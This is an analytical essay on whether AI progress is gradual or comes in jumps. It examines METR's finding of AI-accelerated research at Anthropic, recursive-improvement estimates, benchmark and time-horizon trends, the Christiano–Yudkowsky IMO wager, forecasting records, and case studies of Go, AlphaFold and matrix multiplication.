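Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From public models alone, he writes, one could argue that performance took a single step up with Claude Mythos and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. An outsider might therefore have seen a jump where Anthropic's staff saw faster but fairly continuous progress, much as Christiano expected of large private projects.

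The finding complicates forecasts of progress that rely on the usual inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Even well-informed people expected less; according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

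Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more for experiments. With Greenblatt's weights, if AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its experimental computing to match, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, an increase less than half as large. METR's statement about computing power for training doesn't settle this, because experiments are a separate use.

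The two views may differ less than their percentages do. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the original cause. But the distinction matters for prediction and policy. Tadepalli argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments would remove much of the acceleration, and that this is a reason for regulations that restrict computing power.

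One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy also depends on what causes progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

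Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Benchmarks of well-specified tasks may also overstate progress on messier work. The assessment is good evidence that the pace has risen but weaker evidence of how much, and outsiders can't use it to work out how much progress a given amount of AI labour produces.

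### What nobody outside the companies can measure

Cunningham and colleagues identify the numbers a forecaster would need. They describe a loop in which better AI models do more research, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better models. The loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself if progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of people and amount of computing power.

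They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With a ratio of 1 between efficiency and research effort, those 7 points would have to triple research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15 percent more effort per point. To estimate the actual increase, they spread the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 percent per point, and they consider the fourfold gain very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

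The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If it grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their review, and their other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, which is below the estimated 9 percent.

They name three of the biggest unknowns. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies. The second is how the companies divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI models. There are no public data on spending on running AI models, and public staff numbers don't separate researchers from salespeople. The third is how much AI contributes to research, for example what share of technical advances it produces.

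Economists also don't know how well one input can replace another. If AI labour is abundant but experiments are scarce, more AI labour will soon stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this substitution from changes in wages and computing prices was inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

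### If growth in computing slows

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker forecast how AI time horizons would grow if growth in computing power slowed. A time horizon, a measure developed by METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons and computing power had both grown at steady rates since 2019. In their model, computing power also drives algorithmic progress, because researchers need it for experiments, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power.

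If the computing power used for training grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, time horizons would double every eleven to twelve months rather than every seven. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that AI would handle month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability about seven years later than the simple trend implied.

Their model assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more computing power. METR's findings at Anthropic cast some doubt on this, since progress sped up without faster growth in computing power for training. But if Tadepalli is right about experiments, computing power may still have been essential. Gundlach and colleagues' work also suggests a link between computing power and progress, because the largest gains in efficiency appeared only in models trained with a lot of computing power.

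A slowdown could also come from the way developers divide their computing power. While reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of the total, a developer can expand it about a hundredfold by doubling the total and giving it all of the increase. Once it uses half, it can't grow much faster than the total. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow for this reason, with the doubling time of time horizons going from about 3.5 months back to seven by the end of 2026. On 20 November, METR still estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

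## AI benchmark records and forecasts made in advance

We can check Christiano's prediction about deep learning against benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. If he was right, the gain from each new record should have shrunk relative to the average yearly gain as funding and the number of researchers grew.

### Chess and image recognition

Computer chess has one of the longest records of progress in AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since the 1980s by playing them against each other, and the best rating has risen by roughly 50 points a year. AI Impacts found only one notable break from this trend between 1984 and 2018, in 2008, when the best program was about 200 points, or four years, ahead. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the available game points.

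In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that the chess curve would jump a little for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, then level off, then jump again for DeepMind's programs. The Swedish association's ratings show neither jump. But the association rates only programs that people can run on ordinary computers, so its list never included Deep Blue or DeepMind's AlphaZero. This record is the smoothest in AI partly because it excludes the machines most likely to have broken the trend.

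In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network called AlexNet. Trained only on the contest's images, it had an error rate of 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used older methods.

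| Year | Winner's error rate | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

At the previous year's rate, AlexNet's gain would have taken almost four years, so it put results about three years ahead of schedule, but a single earlier change is a poor basis for a trend. The later results fit Christiano's prediction less well. Most competitors soon switched to deep networks and the field became crowded, yet the winners of 2014 and 2015 removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet had. By that measure, AlexNet looks like the start of a faster pace. The contest took place only once a year, so we can't tell whether each year's gain came in one step or several.

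### EfficientZero and a neglected test

EfficientZero, the Atari program that Yudkowsky brought up in November 2021, came from a field with far fewer researchers. According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), after two hours of play its median score across the games was 109 percent of a human's and its mean was 194 percent. These scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best.

Yudkowsky thought that ratio was a meaningless measure of progress. He wanted to know how much more play the previous best program would have needed to do equally well, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural unit. Christiano guessed that programs had improved eightfold over the two preceding years. At that rate, the fourfold gain that Gwern estimated would have taken 16 months. It took about a year, so it came about four months early. If the gain was tenfold, which Yudkowsky mentioned as a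 possibility, it came a little over a year early.

EfficientZero combined the methods of two earlier programs. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of each game and used it to search ahead, but the model learned only from rewards and from its estimates of good moves and positions, which gave it little information per frame. SPR, from a small academic group, learned much more from each frame by predicting its own internal representation of the next one, but it didn't search ahead. Beth Barnes, who took part in the discussion, found the idea so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it, since people had been talking about it around 2018.

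Christiano took this as a sign that hardly anyone had been trying. MuZero did not hold the record on this test when DeepMind published it. He thought academics would probably have expected the combination to work, but MuZero was hard for them to rebuild. He also counted only eight games where the gain was both large and clearly faster than the previous one.

Richard Ngo, another participant, objected that DeepMind saw Atari games and learning from little data as steps towards AGI. If so, the fact that it had not worked on this test was a problem for a theory in which people crowd into important work. Christiano doubted that the test mattered much to DeepMind. He said that if DeepMind had put in at least as much effort and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of making big progress. He would then have counted the result against his view,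 but not as a refutation.

That answer is fair but hard to check, because nobody had recorded how much effort went into the test. Yudkowsky concluded instead that if a useful combination can go untried for two years because nobody is working on that test, the same could happen with the work that leads to AGI. EfficientZero did not come from a crowded field, so it is weak evidence about such fields either way.

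It was also the smallest of the three jumps when measured in years, though it came from the least crowded field. Measuring in years makes large steps in fast-moving fields look small, so this result may be weaker evidence against Christiano's view than it appears.

### Benchmarks by the thousand

Larger collections of benchmarks avoid the problem of choosing cases. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. They sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape, leaving out any with fewer than five records or less than a year of history.

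| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

Extending the recent trend would have predicted fewer than half of these curves well. Many of the curves that levelled off had probably reached the test's maximum score, so they don't show whether AI stopped improving. The late bursts are harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. Gains on language tasks were modest until 2018, and large gains then clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. The number of benchmarks with new records had started growing faster in 2017 and 2018, so gains got larger while the field was becoming more crowded.

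Ott and colleagues found that attention was very uneven across benchmarks. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22 percent appeared in as many papers as all the rest. A typical benchmark therefore does not attract many teams, even though the industry has many. The study did not relate the shape of a benchmark's curve to the number of teams working on it, which would be the direct way to check Christiano's claim.

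Large collaborations tend to set the records on popular AI benchmarks. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on shared authorship and other information. Communities were more likely to set records if they spanned several institutions, included both universities and companies, and stayed active for a long time. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021) adds that communities were also more likely to set records if they included a technology giant such as Google or Microsoft.

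Christiano expects large coalitions to beat small ones, and this finding is consistent with that. It doesn't show that size was the cause, since strong teams attract rich partners, and a community that submits more results has more chances at a record. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn that their results can't be extended beyond the popular benchmarks they chose. The EfficientZero researchers were at two universities and a research institute in Shanghai, and they worked on a test that the largest AI labs had mostly ignored.

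Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that company blog posts and press releases, where developers choose which tests to highlight, have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where state-of-the-art results are reported. A company that picks its best results can make its progress look more sudden than it was. Indexes that an outside group compiles from many tests are harder to distort this way.

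### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most useful benchmark data comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI lists every model's score and release date, so we can calculate how much each new record improved on the previous one.

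| Period | New records | Average step | Largest step | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | 2 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 26 |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 13 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 15 |

The two large steps in late 2024 came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1. The first of these, o1-mini, raised the record by 6.6 points less than three months after the previous record was set. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken a little over a year, so the jump put the record about ten months ahead. At 3 points a year, the rate at which the record had actually been rising, the jump put it about two years ahead. The faster pace also lasted, as it did after most of the historical jumps that Grace examined.

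This is the clearest jump in the index, and it happened in a field that had already attracted billions of dollars. An earlier jump may have been larger. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, while the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later scored only 113. The index has too little data from before GPT-4 to show how far that jump departed from the trend.

After 2024 the steps between records were small and stayed about the same size. The largest step in 2025 accounted for 22 percent of that year's gain, and the largest in the first half of 2026 equaled 21 percent of a year's gain at the current pace. Spending on AI rose enormously over the same period. These eighteen months therefore don't support Christiano's prediction that the steps would shrink, but a modest change could easily go undetected because the uncertainty in a single model's score is often about 3 points in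 each direction, which is more than most of the steps. Companies also choose when to release models, and more frequent releases make the steps smaller even if the underlying research progress is just as uneven.

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174. Even if the previous record had been set the day before, that jump would equal only about four months of progress at the earlier pace of 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 162.5 in June, so the best score rose by about 11.5 points in five months, or 27 points a year. That is about twice the earlier pace, and roughly the acceleration that METR estimated inside Anthropic. The gains are better described as a faster pace than as a jump, although five months is a short time to measure a pace.

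Scores on a single test can jump while the index moves gradually. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent a few months later. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75 percent. The record therefore rose by 13 points, an ordinary gain for the field, even though the two Anthropic models were almost 80 points apart.

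### Time horizons

For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that it had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that took people about that long.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated how the doubling time had changed by August 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate.

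| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend from 2019 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 110 days | 10-fold |

The doubling time fell in every row, and no single model accounts for the change. Time horizons are the best evidence that AI progress has sped up. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached only about seven hours.

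Estimates of individual models' time horizons are too uncertain to reveal jumps. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. If horizons were doubling every seven months, that increase should have taken about nine months. Progress could have jumped more than six months ahead of the trend, or the difference could be noise. The estimates are this uncertain because METR had few very long tasks and had to guess how long a person would need for many of them.

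These problems matter much less for the pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. An error that affects all the horizons by the same factor moves the curve up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. METR may, for instance, have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

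### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is the hardest of the recent measures to interpret. It gives the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

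The score rose from 2.5 to 21 percent over roughly the first year, and a single release then added another 20 points. That gain was equal to about 13 months of progress at the first year's rate, which would make it a larger jump than any in the Epoch index since 2024. But if freelance projects are like the earlier example of a 50-step task that one mistake ruins, scores of 2.5, 21 and 41.3 percent correspond to error rates per step of 7.1, 3.1 and 1.8 percent. Measured by the proportional fall in the error rate, the last improvement was equal to about eight months of progress.

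There may well have been a jump, though its size depends on the scale, and three scores in a year are too few to establish a trend. The figures for the newest models also come from the company whose model did best. A client deciding whether to hire an agent can reasonably ignore these issues, because the percentage of acceptable projects is the right scale for that decision.

### A wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

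Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to agree on something to bet on. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) defines the question as whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16.

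Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally problem 6 but problem 3 for certain combinations of topics. He raised his estimate for a gold medal from a much lower starting point after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, since some problems are nearly mechanical and an AI with four attempts might get an easy year.

No money was at stake. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. People who expect ordinary progress need many bets to prove their point, partly because they gain so little credit each time an unlikely event doesn't happen.

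In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved the same five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Neither solved problem 6, so Christiano's other forecast held up. People disagreed about whether the wager's deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. On a prediction market about the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano preferred the stricter reading, that the AI must exist before the contest. He later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

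The date of the gold medal surprised most forecasters, but the advance over 2024 was small. Google's systems had solved four of the six problems that year and missed gold by one point. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the two years using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. In 2025, five of the six problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". The hardest problem that Google's AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40, well above any that the 2025 models solved.

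Epoch AI concludes that the main advance was in reliability, because the models produced five complete proofs with only one submission each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, could sometimes solve the hardest of the five and came close on two others. Christiano had foreseen that a lucky draw of problems might decide the bet. With a more typical set, the same models might have missed gold, in which case he would have won.

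He had also said beforehand that losing would raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the steady growth of machine learning does. But he didn't think a loss would be much evidence about crowded fields or extending trends, because investment in automated theorem proving had been low and there was hardly any trend to extend. The gold medals then came from general language models, in which companies had invested heavily, so counting only the money spent on theorem proving would have left out the most important spending.

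### Forecasting from inputs or from the trend

Other people had forecast the same event. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast a wide range of risks and technologies. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they assigned to AI developments that later happened.

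| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts were about as sceptical of Olympiad gold as Christiano, and the superforecasters were far more so. By Christiano's scoring method, Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by almost three bits. Users of a play-money market on the wager were more optimistic than any of them. Soon after the market opened in 2022, its price was 58 percent, before one bettor brought it down to 40. A single event can't show who forecasts better, but the superforecasters' low probabilities on all four questions suggest that they underestimated how fast AI would progress. Both they and the experts expected hydrogen from renewable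 electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, including many unrelated to AI, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Extending a trend would not have helped forecast whether an AI would win a medal that none had come close to winning.

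Inputs such as computing power can predict some benchmark scores fairly well. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used the computing power behind language models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a collection of difficult tasks. It was 18 points for single tasks, because luck and quirks don't average out on a single task. Like a scaling law, this method requires knowing the future model's computing power. Someone forecasting 2028 scores in 2026 would have to predict that too, which adds error that Owen's figures don't include.

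Forecasts of recent AI progress based on inputs have not been more accurate than extending the trend. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. If those arguments were right, time horizons might have reached eight hours by August. METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at a little over two hours. The seven-month doubling trend would have given about an hour and a half, which was low but much closer. Developers did expand both inputs, but Greenblatt noted that no very large jump followed.

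*METR Time Horizons* made the opposite error. It predicted a slowdown, but simply extending the fast trend would have correctly predicted the pace. In both cases, the forecaster knew roughly what developers would buy but misjudged what it would achieve. This does not show that inputs are useless for forecasting, and two cases are too few to say whether the problem is a general weakness.

Forecasting by extending a trend still requires choosing which trend to extend. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. A doubling time of 210 days gives about 18 hours, and one of 135 days gives about 38. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes starting from the slower trend and raising her estimate to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real. By March, when Opus 4.6 had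 already reached about 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too low. But in November the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, only slightly above the 24 she had forecast. The new tasks are harder, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, and she may have been right that she had underestimated AI.

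## When one lab outpaces a whole field

An average over many benchmarks can rise steadily while one lab gets far ahead of everyone else on a single problem. This has happened in Go, in predicting the shapes of proteins, and in the theory of matrix multiplication. All three have records of earlier results, so we can estimate the size of each jump.

### Go

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and the search methods that beat the world chess champion in 1997 worked poorly for Go. Go programs still improved, by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 according to Christiano. A stone is a step in strength between amateur players. DeepMind equated it with 230 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. By 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs.

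Very few people worked on earlier Go programs. The French researcher Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest, largely by himself. DeepMind had about twenty people working on AlphaGo and could use Google's computers. AlphaGo kept the kind of search Coulom had introduced in 2006 and added deep neural networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. One network picked out promising moves and another estimated which side was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

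In September 2021 Christiano estimated how far ahead of schedule AlphaGo was. The version that beat Fan Hui was close to the trend. It was four or five stones stronger than the programs of about four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, was further ahead. DeepMind's ratings put it about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so it came 11 years early. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and a little more because a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate differences in strength. That left seven to nine years, though his overall best guess was about ten.

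Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress. The gaps between professional ranks are much smaller than those between amateur ranks, and he worried that somebody had found, in hindsight, a unit that made the result seem predictable. He doubted that the 2012 programs had been as good as strong amateurs outside special conditions such as timed matches, and he considered it an enormous leap to go from their level to that of a top professional in four years. Christiano answered that he used "stone" only as a name for a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

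The Elo figures are uncertain too. An early version of AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the program that had defeated Lee, which is consistent with any gap of more than about 600 points. DeepMind had to infer larger gaps from chains of games between intermediate versions. But even a five-year jump would be large, and neither man thought it was smaller than that.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more about what the jump meant. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go playing strength. Christiano replied that programs could improve so much because people had invested extremely little in making them better at Go. The first AlphaGo had taken far more engineering than any earlier attempt. He also granted that if AI that improves AI advanced the way AlphaGo Zero had, its progress would be extremely fast.

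Other groups caught up quickly once they put money and people into the problem, which fits Christiano's explanation well. The Chinese company Tencent had a professional-strength program within about a year of the Lee match. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released a program based on the same design that won all 20 of its games against leading Korean professionals. A year later, a free program called KataGo overtook Facebook's with 19 days of training on fewer than 30 processors.

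### Protein structure

Predicting protein structures is a harder case for Christiano, because many people were already working on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Predictions score from 0 to 100 depending on how many of the amino acids are close to their true positions. A prediction that scores about 90 is comparable in accuracy to an experimental result.

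On the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, the best team's median score was roughly 30 to 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind first entered in 2018 and scored nearly 60 with a program called AlphaFold. In 2020 a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, scored 87.

| Measure | DeepMind | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hard structures predicted well, 2018 | 24 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| Combined score relative to the average team, 2020 | 244 | 91 |
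| Median error in the protein's backbone, 2020 | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, so AlphaFold 2's typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on the same problem, estimated that progress at the 2018 contest was about twice the usual amount. If that year's rise of nearly 20 points equaled four years of ordinary progress, the normal pace was about five points a year. At that pace, the total rise by 2020 would have taken more than nine years instead of four, which puts the field at least five years ahead. This calculation overstates the pace of the older methods, because the best median score had hardly risen in the previous decade.

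AlQuraishi contrasted the result with Go, on which only a handful of researchers had worked. Dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total, had spent decades on protein structure, but DeepMind beat them with about ten people, most of them machine learning specialists. He took this as evidence that academic science is badly organised for such problems. The groups competed with one another and were slow to share ideas between contests. Students and junior researchers also need papers of their own, which makes it hard to put thirty people on a single system, as DeepMind did for AlphaFold 2.

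AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies. They had the money, and protein structures matter far more to them than to Google's parent company, but an outsider with almost no experience in molecular science beat them too. He blamed their narrow focus on particular drug targets. A drug company can patent a drug, but a general method for predicting structures helps its competitors almost as much once the idea is public. Solving the problem was worth a great deal, but no drug company stood to collect much of that value, as with the cancer-prevention trials that few companies wanted to run.

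AlphaFold built on academic research and public data. Amino acids that touch tend to mutate together, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which parts are close to each other. Academic groups had developed this idea and had already applied deep networks to it. DeepMind predicted distances instead of just contacts, as at least one academic group was also doing, and engineered the whole system better. AlphaFold 2 adapted the attention mechanism of the transformer from language models. It also learned from about 170,000 structures in the public Protein Data Bank. A common estimate is roughly $100,000 per structure, so replacing them would cost about $17 billion. Most of the money behind AlphaFold was therefore public money that governments had spent for other purposes.

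Other groups soon built comparable programs. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had seen only a short presentation of AlphaFold 2 when it built RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. The laboratory published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, less than eight months after the contest results and the same day DeepMind released its own code. AlQuraishi and his collaborators then rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold, trained the new program from scratch and matched the original's accuracy in 2022. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing the code, and researchers at MIT published a comparable open program about six months later.

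Yudkowsky used AlphaFold to illustrate thresholds. The first version led directly to the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing experiments. The rise in its accuracy score from 60 to 87 mattered more to biologists than a rise from 30 to 57 would have. In 2021 he added that neither version had yet had much effect on the world, since approving a vaccine takes far longer than designing one. Although the score jumped, the AlphaFold case is therefore still consistent with Christiano's point that valuable things take a lot of further work.

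### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81. Since then researchers have tried to find the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n that any method can approach. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

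By 1987 the best known exponent for matrix multiplication was about 2.376. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) quotes the computer scientist François Le Gall describing later gains as "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". Even an unexpected new technique in 2023 lowered the exponent by only about 0.001. The record was 2.371339 when OpenAI applied an unreleased model to the problem. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI got below 2.258 in late September 2026 and reached 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. It also reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, with the exact value formalised in Lean, a proof checker.

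The size of this jump depends enormously on which earlier period sets the trend.

| Period used for the trend | Average fall per year | OpenAI's gain in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1987 | 0.048 | 2.5 |
| 1969 to 2024 | 0.008 | 15 |
| 1987 to 2024 | 0.0001 | Nearly 1,100 |

The last row is the natural choice for someone forecasting in 2024, and it makes this jump larger than all but a few in the AI Impacts study. If 9/4 is the exact value, human researchers made 84 percent of all possible progress by lowering the upper bound from 3 to 2.371, and OpenAI's model made the remaining 16 percent. Christiano's claim that jumps provide a minority of progress holds even here.

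#### Who had worked on it

About nine people made all the improvements between 1987 and 2024. Others tried and failed, or proved that particular methods could not go much further. Funding came mostly from university salaries and ordinary research grants. Employing twenty people full-time on the problem since 1987, at $200,000 a year each, would have cost about $150 million, and actual spending was probably lower. DeepMind had also used AI to search for better ways to multiply small matrices of fixed size, but progress on that is measured differently from progress on the exponent.

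The researchers also shared an approach. Every record since 1987 came from the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. In 2014 Le Gall and two colleagues proved that a broad family of such methods, built on the same identity, could never bring the exponent below 2.3078. Adding more people to that line of work would have produced more small gains and then none, just as more attempts add little in the search for better superconductors if they all start from the same place.

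#### How OpenAI's model did it

The model started from polynomials. If one polynomial has *a* coefficients and another has *b*, multiplying them term by term takes *ab* multiplications. Their product has only *a* + *b* − 1 coefficients, so it is enough to evaluate both polynomials at *a* + *b* − 1 points, multiply each pair of values, and find the polynomial that passes through the results. With a hundred coefficients each, this takes 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

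*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains how such savings carry over to matrices. Multiplying a vector by a single number is the simplest case of both polynomial and matrix multiplication. The proof takes many polynomial multiplications that share one factor and require little computation, and breaks them into multiplications of a vector by a number. In one step, two equal multiplications become a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one. In another, a single large multiplication yields three smaller ones. Two of the three are easy to see, because they use the lowest and highest coefficients of the long polynomial. Surprisingly, the third fits into the gap between them once its inputs and outputs are rearranged.

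After many such steps the pieces combine into a large matrix multiplication. For an n^a by n^b matrix times an n^b by n^c matrix, where the three sizes are not too unequal, the exponent is at most

(ab + bc + ca)² / (4abc).

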